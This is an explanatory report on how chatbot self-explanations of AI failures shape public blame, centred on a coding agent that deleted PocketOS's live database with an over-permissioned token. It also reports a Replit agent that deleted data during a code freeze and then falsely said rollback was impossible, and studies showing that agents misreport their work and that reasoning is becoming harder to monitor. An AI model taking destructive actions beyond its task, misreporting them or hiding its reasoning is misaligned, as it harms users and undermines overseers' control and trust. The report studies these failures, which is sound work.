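# How Chatbot Explanations Shape Public Judgments of Responsibility for AI Failures

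## What happens when a chatbot is asked why an AI failed

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people often ask a chatbot why it happened. Some ask the system that failed, and its answer is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it produced an output or took an action. Others ask a different chatbot or see a chatbot's answer in the news. The answer may describe the AI as a culprit, as a mere machine, or as one part of an arrangement that people set up. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have studied parts of what happens next: how people picture the AI, whom they blame for the harm, and whether they keep trusting and supervising such systems as before.

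### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

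By Crane's account, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when a login credential did not match. It found an API token, a code that gives a program access to another service, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also be used to delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on that volume. The newest copy Crane could recover at that point was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to pick up cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild records from payment histories,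 calendars and e-mails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. Its first-person reply quoted an instruction against guessing, followed by "that's exactly what I did", listed the checks it had skipped, and said "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called the reply a confession. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described it as an apology, although the text Crane published contains neither "sorry" nor "apologise". Similar stories followed. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

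Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but relied on written instructions that a model could fail to follow. He also wrote that Railway gave every token full permissions, deleted volumes on request and kept backups beside the data. He put off the question of what responsibility Anthropic's model bore.

Cursor's side is largely missing. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, mentions a request for comment to Cursor and Anthropic but includes no reply from either. The only statements from Cursor are older ones that Crane quoted. They come from Cursor's documentation on its guardrails and from an employee who admitted in December 2025 to "a critical bug" in a mode that should have restrained agents.

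Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an old endpoint (an address where software accepts commands) that lacked the company's usual delay before deletion. In Railway's post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that deletions through the company's website already waited 48 hours and that Railway had now extended the delay to commands from other programs. Railway also kept separate disaster backups off site. Leib reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, half an hour after Cooper stepped in. The outage was real, but the lasting loss Crane described in his first post did not happen.

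The two sides still disagree about whether Railway let users limit a token's powers. Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Neither disputes that this one was a Railway token and could delete live data. Second-hand reports are less reliable on such details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib, in one line, attributes Cursor to Railway. These errors matter for blame because each brings in a company that had no part in the deletion or gives one company another's role.

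### What produced the command and the confession

A language model is a program that takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build an answer. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of writing well, then adjust them further so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. In a chatbot, the text is a conversation. An agent is a language model that can also use tools. Some of its output is commands, which the surrounding software runs before adding the results to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, tools let agents search files, use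 login keys and call outside services, among other things. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adopts a definition in which an agent performs complex, goal-directed actions across several domains with limited outside control.

The model was Claude Opus 4.6, running inside the Cursor software. It received Crane's safety rules as text in a file along with its task, and it later received his question as text too. It could produce an accurate list of broken rules by comparing the rules with the record of its commands, if it still had access to that record. Crane showed the rules file and the session log to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, who asked him whether the confession came from the original session or a fresh one. ServiceNow sells control systems for AI agents and has an interest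 in what people conclude from the incident, but the question is a good one. A self-explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, which is a separate matter from how well it reads.

### Three kinds of account

An *agentive account* attributes beliefs, motives, choices or feelings to the AI. An agentive account of this deletion is that the agent guessed, ignored its rules and chose by itself to delete the volume. The confession takes this form, as does much of Crane's own narrative. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated that attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science relevant to designing AI explanations, describes experiments from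 1944 in which viewers attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to moving shapes, and argues that people will expect explanations of machines in the same terms.

A *deflationary account* reduces the AI to a statistical next-word predictor that produced a likely-looking command, which other software then ran. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News offered several versions of this account. One wrote that the agent does not decide to do something and then do it, but "just outputs text". On this view, Crane misunderstood what he was talking to when he asked his question.

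An *organisational account* names the permissions, safeguards and human decisions that made the failure possible. In this case, a token meant for web domains could erase live data, and no person or program checked the command before the data was lost. *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (Priebe, 2026), a lawyer's analysis for the firm Seyfarth Shaw, lists four such failures: a credential with too much power, no confirmation step, backups stored with the data, and no human approval for irreversible actions. The analysis wrongly calls the command "unauthenticated", which makes Railway look worse than it was, since the command carried a valid token.

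These accounts can all be true of one event, because they describe different parts of it. Abdelwahab uses all three in a single post. He writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", calls it a "next word predictor machine" in the next sentence, and devotes most of the post to missing guardrails. The kind of account also does not determine who gets the blame. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" is agentive, but the word "customer" also places the problem on PocketOS's side. Someone giving an organisational account can blame Railway for its endpoint or Crane for leaving a token in a file. Many of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, and one put the blame "entirely on the author" of the post.

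### From the explanation to oversight

Several steps lie between an AI failure and any change in how people run AI systems. First, someone explains the failure. The explanation informs a person's *mental model*, their working picture of what a system is, how it works and what it will do next. People use that picture to judge who deserves blame. Their *trust* in the system (an attitude) and their *reliance* on it (acting on what it says) may also change. The last step is *oversight*, in which people check, correct and stop AI systems, and investigate their failures.

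Crane treated the confession as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing", as if the system knew its rules and could report on itself. But he blamed Cursor and Railway, and used the AI's words as evidence against them. He seems to have kept his trust in AI generally. Leib quotes him as "still extremely bullish on AI" and determined to use it every day, with the reservation "I thought we were protected". He wanted oversight to change, and asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with limited permissions, and backups stored separately.

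Other readers interpreted the same text differently. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubted that a chatbot can confess or apportion fault at all, and added that such a forceful confession would raise the worry that the user had made the mistake. Futurism warned that Crane's account of the incident relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. An AI's explanation of its own failure can also enter the record of what happened before anyone begins to assign blame, and then be repeated in later accounts.

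### Cause, blame, legal fault and the duty to repair

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

Under the usual legal test, an act counts as *causing the harm* if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, the PocketOS deletion had several causes, including the agent's command, the token in the file and the endpoint's lack of a delay.

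*Deserving blame* is a moral judgment against someone or something for a bad outcome. People distinguish it from causation. Carro and Lagnado gave participants short stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate cause and blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI scored 62 for causing the loss and 47 for blame, while the user scored 82 and 87. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI's scores rose to about 80 and 74. The second story is closer to PocketOS, where a person set the task and the agent chose the method, although nobody at PocketOS was indifferent to the rules.

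*Legal fault* is the share of responsibility that a court can assign to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI system cannot hold any under current American law on civil wrongs because it is not a legal person. Of the 199 American mock jurors in their experiment, 36% assigned some fault to the AI before they learned that the law rules this out. The researchers call these shares of fault "blame", but the figures do not measure moral condemnation.

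*The duty to put things right* covers restoring what people lost, paying compensation and preventing a repeat. It can fall on someone who bears little fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the remaining $99,000 from the defendant who is only 1% at fault. At PocketOS, Railway restored the data and changed its endpoint while maintaining that its system had handled a valid request as designed.

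Responsibility for an AI failure can fall on the AI, the developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts it into service, the user who gives it the task, or the victim. Any of the five can be a cause or be blamed, but only the people and companies can be legally at fault or have a duty to repair the harm. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly. They also faulted the human in the conversation for not walking away or switching to another model, and some traced the behaviour back to the programmer.

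Real cases fit these roles loosely. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has a *Cursor* page that lists Cursor as a developer in the PocketOS incident, though Anthropic built the model. Its *Jer Crane* page lists Crane as deployer, but he was also the user, in the sense that his company set the task, and a victim, along with the rental firms and their customers. Railway's endpoint was part of the cause, but Railway fits none of the five roles.

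### Which links researchers have tested

Existing experiments each cover only part of the sequence from an AI failure, through a chatbot's explanation, to a judgment of responsibility. Carro and Lagnado measured ratings of cause and blame, and Nguyen and colleagues measured percentages of legal fault, including fault for a loss of data in one scenario. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the description of the failure and no chatbot explained it. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* likewise records reactions to scenarios. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) comes closer to studying a chatbot's confession, since it compares rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. It mainly measures which apology users prefer, with a question about whether they would keep using the chatbot, and does not measure how they judge the companies involved.

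No known experiment has tested how a chatbot's explanation of an AI failure affects people's understanding of the system, their blame, their trust and the way they supervise the next task, all in one study. The PocketOS case can't fill this gap because the agent gave only one published answer, and the public read it in a post that already accused Cursor and Railway. Nobody can tell how readers would have judged the same deletion if the agent had called itself a text predictor or pointed to the token.

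## Whether a chatbot knows why it failed

A chatbot's answer to "why did you do that?" can be no better than the information behind it, and fluent wording makes it hard to tell how much information that was. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts Lemkin's report that the agent deleted the application's live database during a declared code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Replit's rollback did restore the data, so a user who believed the agent would have given up on a recoverable database.

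### What the model can draw on

When a user asks about a failure, the model's input usually includes the conversation so far, along with instructions from the developer or deployer that the user may not see. For an agent, it may also include a log of commands and their results. With this information, a model can correctly match its commands to the rules they broke, as the PocketOS agent may have done in its confession. In a long session, though, the software may cut or summarise older parts of the log. Other facts never enter the input. For example, a deletion command does not usually return a list of the hosting company's backups, so an agent has to look up whether a rollback exists.

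Some chatbots can search the web. A search may find a company's incident report, but it may also find rumours, other users' guesses and the chatbot's own earlier answers.

A chatbot can fill any remaining gaps in its explanation by drawing on its training text, which contains many apologies, incident reports and stories about malfunctioning machines. It can therefore produce a plausible cause for almost any failure. But the training text normally predates the failure, so it contains no record of what happened.

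The remaining possible source is the model's own internal state. A model chooses each token by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. It can use the activations from earlier tokens when it writes later ones, so some trace of the computation behind a bad command may still be available when the user asks about it. Experiments can test whether this trace affects the model's answer.

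### The failed model, a fresh copy and another chatbot

A model questioned in the same session in which it failed can draw on the conversation, whatever survives of the log, and possibly some of its earlier activations. A fresh copy of the model in a new conversation has none of these, though it shares the failed model's trained habits and might describe how such a model tends to behave. If someone pastes the complete text of the failed session into the fresh copy, it recomputes much the same activations, and the difference between the two nearly disappears. A chatbot built on another model can read the same log, but it has no access to the failed model's activations and can only infer from the outside why the model failed.

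A chatbot may lack the information it needs to explain a failure, as Grok's statements about its own suspension show. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of its built-in chatbot, Grok. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) write in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that users asked Grok to explain and received inconsistent answers. Their analysis was published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group that campaigns against describing chatbots as people. Elon Musk, who controlled both X and Grok's developer, then posted that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but his second claim was probably right, because X suspended the account and even perfect access to its own activations would not have given Grok the reason.

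Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it had become manic and delusional. ChatGPT replied at length that it had failed him by encouraging such thinking. They argue that the reply cannot be a real admission, since the model only produces text that resembles error analysis. Their claim is too sweeping if the son's messages were still in the chat, because ChatGPT could then have compared its earlier replies with ordinary mental health advice and correctly described what was wrong with them, though it could not have learned from the chat why its training had made those replies likely.

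A chatbot explaining another program's decisions can have the right data and still give the wrong reason. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a test in which three older language models explained a program's decisions about electricity. Each model received 20 cases in which the program had taken a demonstrably wrong action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fluently justified the action in 16 cases each, and Gemini did so in 19. The figures they quoted were correct, but they presented the mistakes as being cautious about cost, smoothing demand or following a forecast. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, but all three rationalised most of the errors.

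### How the question shapes the answer

A blogger at AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to explain events that never took place. In a conversation with no history, the blogger complained that ChatGPT had recommended a giraffe as a start-up's chief executive, and asked for an explanation and a formal apology. ChatGPT answered that it had relied too heavily on charisma and "a commanding physical presence". It also apologised for advising the blogger to trade a cow for three beans. When the blogger accused it of releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, it accepted the charge and listed the measures it said it was already taking to remove them.

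ChatGPT may have been playing along with an obvious joke in these cases, but that is a less likely explanation for its response to the blogger's complaint about radishes. It apologised for telling the blogger to plant them too late and explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, although it had given no such advice. The examples show that a chatbot can apologise for a mistake it did not make and give a specific, technically sensible reason for it. The blog presents only a handful of chosen examples and gives no count of how often ChatGPT corrected a false premise, so it does not show how common the behaviour is or whether newer models share it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a milder, everyday version, in which a chatbot tells the user "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then often makes another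 error.

A question can also invite a justification. The explainers of the electricity program received a standard request to explain an action, without an accusation, and mostly defended it, while ChatGPT mostly confessed when accused. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison. A direct test would ask one model about one real failure in several wordings.

The wording of a question can affect what a chatbot reports about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study of internal states rather than failures, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 the vague question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The model said yes in 20% of runs in which nobody had altered its processing. When the prompt instead explained that researchers could plant a thought in the model's processing and asked whether it detected one, it reported a planted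 thought in none of 100 unaltered runs. Similarly, asking "why did you panic?" suggests a motive to the model, while asking "which commands did you run before the deletion?" directs it to the log.

### What agents report and what they did

Researchers can compare coding agents' self-reports with logs on a large scale. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. The study matched the statements in each final report to log entries and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Given only the report, a language model could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, measured by the types of action.

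Coverage did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, so a thin report gave no warning of a bad session. This is more troubling than low coverage itself, which does not make a report false, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans agents had stated beforehand. In general, the reports did not resemble the plan more than the work. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report shifted towards the plan. Someone investigating a failure most needs the report to match the log in these cases.

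Language models can also be unreliable at checking the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge whether the log supported each claim. A human coder then checked 99 of the claims and rejected 37 of the 66 that the model had accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often the agents' reports were false.

Kaya and colleagues had a firmer basis for checking reports, because they could measure the damage. They gave six small models, which anyone can download and run, control of test databases and set them tasks with hidden hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable report of it, usually because it had used up its allotted turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring let some misleading reports pass. Larger models may do better.

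*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of agents that misstated their own actions, 10.3% of the total. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so the percentage does not show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

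These errors concern particular answers, but Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a more general objection that would apply even to an answer that happened to be correct. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts new text to satisfy the request. A true explanation would refer to what produced the output, such as the training data, the model's parameters (its trained internal numbers) or its activations. If the model has no access to that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not help, because the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

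Sarkar illustrates the danger with a legal brief in which New York lawyers cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said that they were and that legal databases contained them. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its earlier answer, which may still help the user think.

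The argument fits the radishes well, since there was no earlier output to explain. Its weak point is the condition about access. Even if an explanation comes from another run of the model, that run can draw on earlier activations within the same text. Sarkar cites studies in which models misdescribed their reasons, but repeated failure is weaker evidence than is needed to support the "cannot" in the title. Sarkar's standard for an explanation is also demanding. Sarkar acknowledges that people explain their actions to each other successfully without mentioning neurons. An engineer can likewise explain much of a database deletion by pointing to a token with too many permissions, without mentioning activations.

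The disclaimer "I only predict likely words" would not come from self-inspection either. Lindsey observes that a model might correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without examining its own workings. The disclaimer can be true of the model in general and still not explain this particular failure.

### Experiments on introspection

Sarkar argues that models lack *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that they can report and that an outsider could not work out from their behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues later compared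 models' stated judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model seemed to have in reporting on itself.

Song and colleagues also asked models to report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of tokens is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. The model seems to have inferred the setting from the style of its own text, as any reader could have. An agent that reads its log and concludes that it "rushed" may likewise be inferring the cause from what the log shows.

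Models do better at describing habits they acquired in training. Lindsey cites work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different features of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This suggests that a model may sometimes be right about what it tends to do, which is different from knowing what happened on one occasion. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the process as it happens.

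Lindsey tested whether models can report on their current internal states. He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, then added that pattern to the model's activations while it worked on something else. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the model's report against it. Claude Opus 4.1, the most capable model in the study, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the intrusion before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. The result is evidence against the claim that models can never report on their internal states, although Anthropic was testing its own products and the model failed in most trials.

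Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles questioning an agent after it fails. The model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind, but Lindsey forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Planting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. So the model's answer did depend on its earlier internal state, contrary to what one would expect from Sarkar's argument. But the reason it gave was false, because the word had come from Lindsey.

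Singh and colleagues question even the successful detections. In Lindsey's design, planting a concept always also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the subject, without changing its activations. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test. Both often classified the new trials as planted thoughts, and they still could not tell the two cases apart when "manipulated text" was offered as an answer. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but do not claim to have shown that models lack it.

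Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, obtained a clearer negative result from eight open models. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation and asked the model whether anything had changed, with unaltered runs for comparison. Over 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. The pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical classifier could still detect the change from the models' activations, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained specifically for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Ferrara attributes the failure to how the models turn their internal states into words. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, and the question remains open for much larger commercial models.

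*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for a planted "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer took shape, and training could teach the model to name it without error. Without that training, only one form of questioning produced more reports of the state than the comparison runs did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. The study tested pain rather than panic, but its result is a reason for caution about answers like "I panicked". If a model reports a state about as often without the state as with it, its reports are almost no evidence that the state was present.

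Some recent work is more positive. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and traced internal components that influenced whether and where a model reported the change. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That conclusion is fair, and it means that "Large language models cannot explain themselves" is a sensible rule of thumb but too strong as a law. Even the positive results are mostly about detecting something that researchers planted. To explain a failure, a model would have to identify which of many ordinary influences caused it.

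### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This looks like better evidence than a later explanation because it was written before the user asked for one. Researchers test whether the reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, checking that the hint influences the answer, and looking for any mention of it in the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

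Despite this result, some written reasoning can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. A model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps. In other cases the reasoning is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer. The stated reason for a single short command is therefore weaker evidence than the steps of a difficult calculation.

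An agent's written record may also omit the cause of its failure. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the material that agents worked with and examined 30 failed runs by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, across 13 tasks in which it had succeeded with the unaltered material. In 27 of these runs, the agent's reasoning never mentioned that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. The agent expressed passing doubt in two runs and stated a problem in one. It never suspected the actual cause of the failures, which was that someone had altered the instructions, the context or the results from its tools. An agent that later explained such a failure from its own notes would find no clue to the alteration.

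The newest models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One change is that models now solve harder mathematics problems without written working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to the first stage of training, since models that predict text better also reason better without writing out the steps. Some kinds of later training can make models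 better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The absence of a factor from the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it played no part in a failure.

### When a self-explanation is evidence

The value of a self-explanation depends on what it claims. A statement about events, such as which command ran and when, is useful evidence if the model had the complete log and a reader can check the statement against it. The log is then the main evidence, and the explanation helps people navigate it. A statement about the outside world, such as whether a rollback exists or why X suspended an account, should count as evidence only if the record shows that the model checked a reliable source.

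A statement about causes has to meet more conditions. It should come from the model that failed, or from an exact copy given the full text of the session, because no other system could draw on the relevant internal states. The question should not have supplied the answer. A reason the model wrote down before it acted is better evidence than one it wrote afterwards, especially if the task was too hard to do without writing. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a standard way of logging agents' stated reasons, acknowledges that these self-reports may be rationalisations but notes that people can still check them against actions. If an agent claimed to have ruled out a network fault, for instance, they can see whether it ran the relevant checks. This can expose a false reason, but to confirm a true one, an investigator has to change the factor it names and see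 whether the behaviour changes.

For this reason, an agent that reads a complete log can be right about what happened but wrong about why. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that its user needed, and later writes, "I guessed that it was temporary instead of checking". The log can confirm that the agent never opened the folder, but not that it guessed, because the same commands would appear if the folder had a misleading name, if the user had asked it to free up space quickly, or if training had made deletion the usual next step in such a task. Asking the agent again would not help to decide between these causes, but running the task again with a different folder name would.

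## How people get from an explanation to blame

People who read an AI's account of its own failure usually cannot check the reasons it gives. Those reasons can still affect whom they blame, because people judge harm differently depending on whether it was deliberate and, if it was an accident, whether anyone could and should have prevented it. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgments about each other, and have since tested whether parts of the process also apply when people judge machines.

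### The Path Model of Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes this process in its influential Path Model of Blame. The process begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a company losing its customers' bookings. They then look for an agent, meaning a person or group whose action caused the event. If they find no agent, they may feel angry or sad but have nobody to blame. Once they identify an agent, they judge whether the agent caused the event intentionally, and the next steps depend on that judgment.

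If the agent acted intentionally, people consider its reasons. A boy who hurts another boy to protect his sister from a bully has some justification, so people blame him less than a boy who wanted to start a fight. If the agent did not intend the event, people consider whether it had the duty and the capacity to prevent it. Capacity includes being able to foresee the event and to stop it. An agent that had both duty and capacity can receive substantial blame for an accident, while an agent that lacked either should receive little or none.

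People can assign more blame when they hear about a missed precaution. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story pointed out that the driver could have put on a seat belt. An explanation of an AI failure that mentions a missing safeguard may likewise increase blame for whoever could have added it.

People can also blame someone who did not act. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, give the example of a dog that bites a child in a park. People accept that the owner's failure to leash the dog was a cause of the bite. They blame company management for workplace accidents for similar reasons. A company that lets an AI agent work on live data without restraints is in much the same position as the dog's owner.

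It is less clear whether the AI can be the agent in the model. According to Malle and colleagues, people reserve blame for agents that can understand norms, remember them and change their behaviour to follow them, which is why they excuse infants. Readers can therefore blame a language model if they think it has these abilities. If they think it has none, they must blame someone else or no one.

Blame, unlike anger, also requires evidence. A person can call an act wrong without saying why, but it is socially unacceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." People who want to blame someone therefore need evidence about causes, intentions and precautions, and a chatbot's explanation can give them claims to cite whether or not it is faithful. Crane used the PocketOS agent's confession as this kind of evidence.

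The evidence for the model's steps is uneven. Many experiments show that people blame intentional harm more than unintentional harm, but few have tested the effect of duty directly, because most of the stories used give the agent an obvious duty. When Malle and colleagues published the theory, their laboratory had only recently run the first tests of the whole sequence. They treat the order of the steps as a default. Someone who hears of a school shooting, for example, does not stop to wonder whether it was intentional. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares the model with older theories of responsibility, adds that new information can move a judgment from one path to the other. An explanation that arrives after the first reports of a failure could do this.

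Researchers have applied the model to AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree, and linked this to the model's first step, since people saw both as causes of the harm. Nguyen and colleagues turned the steps into yes-or-no questions to estimate each party's fault in their scenarios.

Even the first step is less simple when the agent is a machine rather than a person. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* distinguishes functional badness, such as a glitch or an error, from moral badness, in which a machine violates a moral norm. The boundary depends partly on interpretation, since a user may see a missing reply as a breakdown or as a refusal. People may therefore never look for a culprit if they read that an agent "malfunctioned", whereas the word "violated" already presents the agent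 as the culprit.

### One deletion, three accounts

The PocketOS deletion can show how an explanation changes the inputs to the Path Model. Suppose three readers know the database is gone, but one reads an agentive account of why, another a deflationary account and the third an organisational account. The table gives the model's predictions for each reader, not experimental results.

| Step | Agentive account | Deflationary account | Organisational account |
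|---|---|---|---|
| Broken norm | The agent disobeyed its instructions | Software produced a bad output | Companies left out ordinary safeguards |
| Agent that caused the loss | The AI | Nobody yet, since a text predictor cannot follow norms | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, through what they failed to do |
| Intention | The AI meant to run the command, but perhaps not to destroy live data | None | Nobody meant to lose the data |
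| What the reader considers next | The AI's reasons, or its duty and capacity to check | Whether people should have expected such an output | Each company's duty and capacity to prevent the loss |
| Likely target of blame | The AI | Nobody, or the people who relied on it | One or more of the companies |

The agentive account can lead readers down either path. If the reader thinks that the agent deleted the live data intentionally, its reasons matter, and wanting to fix a login problem is a weak justification. If the reader thinks that the agent meant only to tidy up the test copy, the loss was unintentional, and duty and capacity matter. The published confession contains evidence of both. It quotes the instruction against guessing, which indicates that the agent had a duty to check, and lists the checks the agent skipped, which suggests that it could have made them.

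"I panicked" is just as agentive, but it would affect blame differently. Panic is a mental state, but unlike a goal or a belief, it is not a reason for deleting a database. In a human, it would suggest a loss of control, which would make the person less able to prevent the harm. An AI that claims to have panicked may therefore get less blame than one that claims to have weighed its options, even if both seem equally humanlike.

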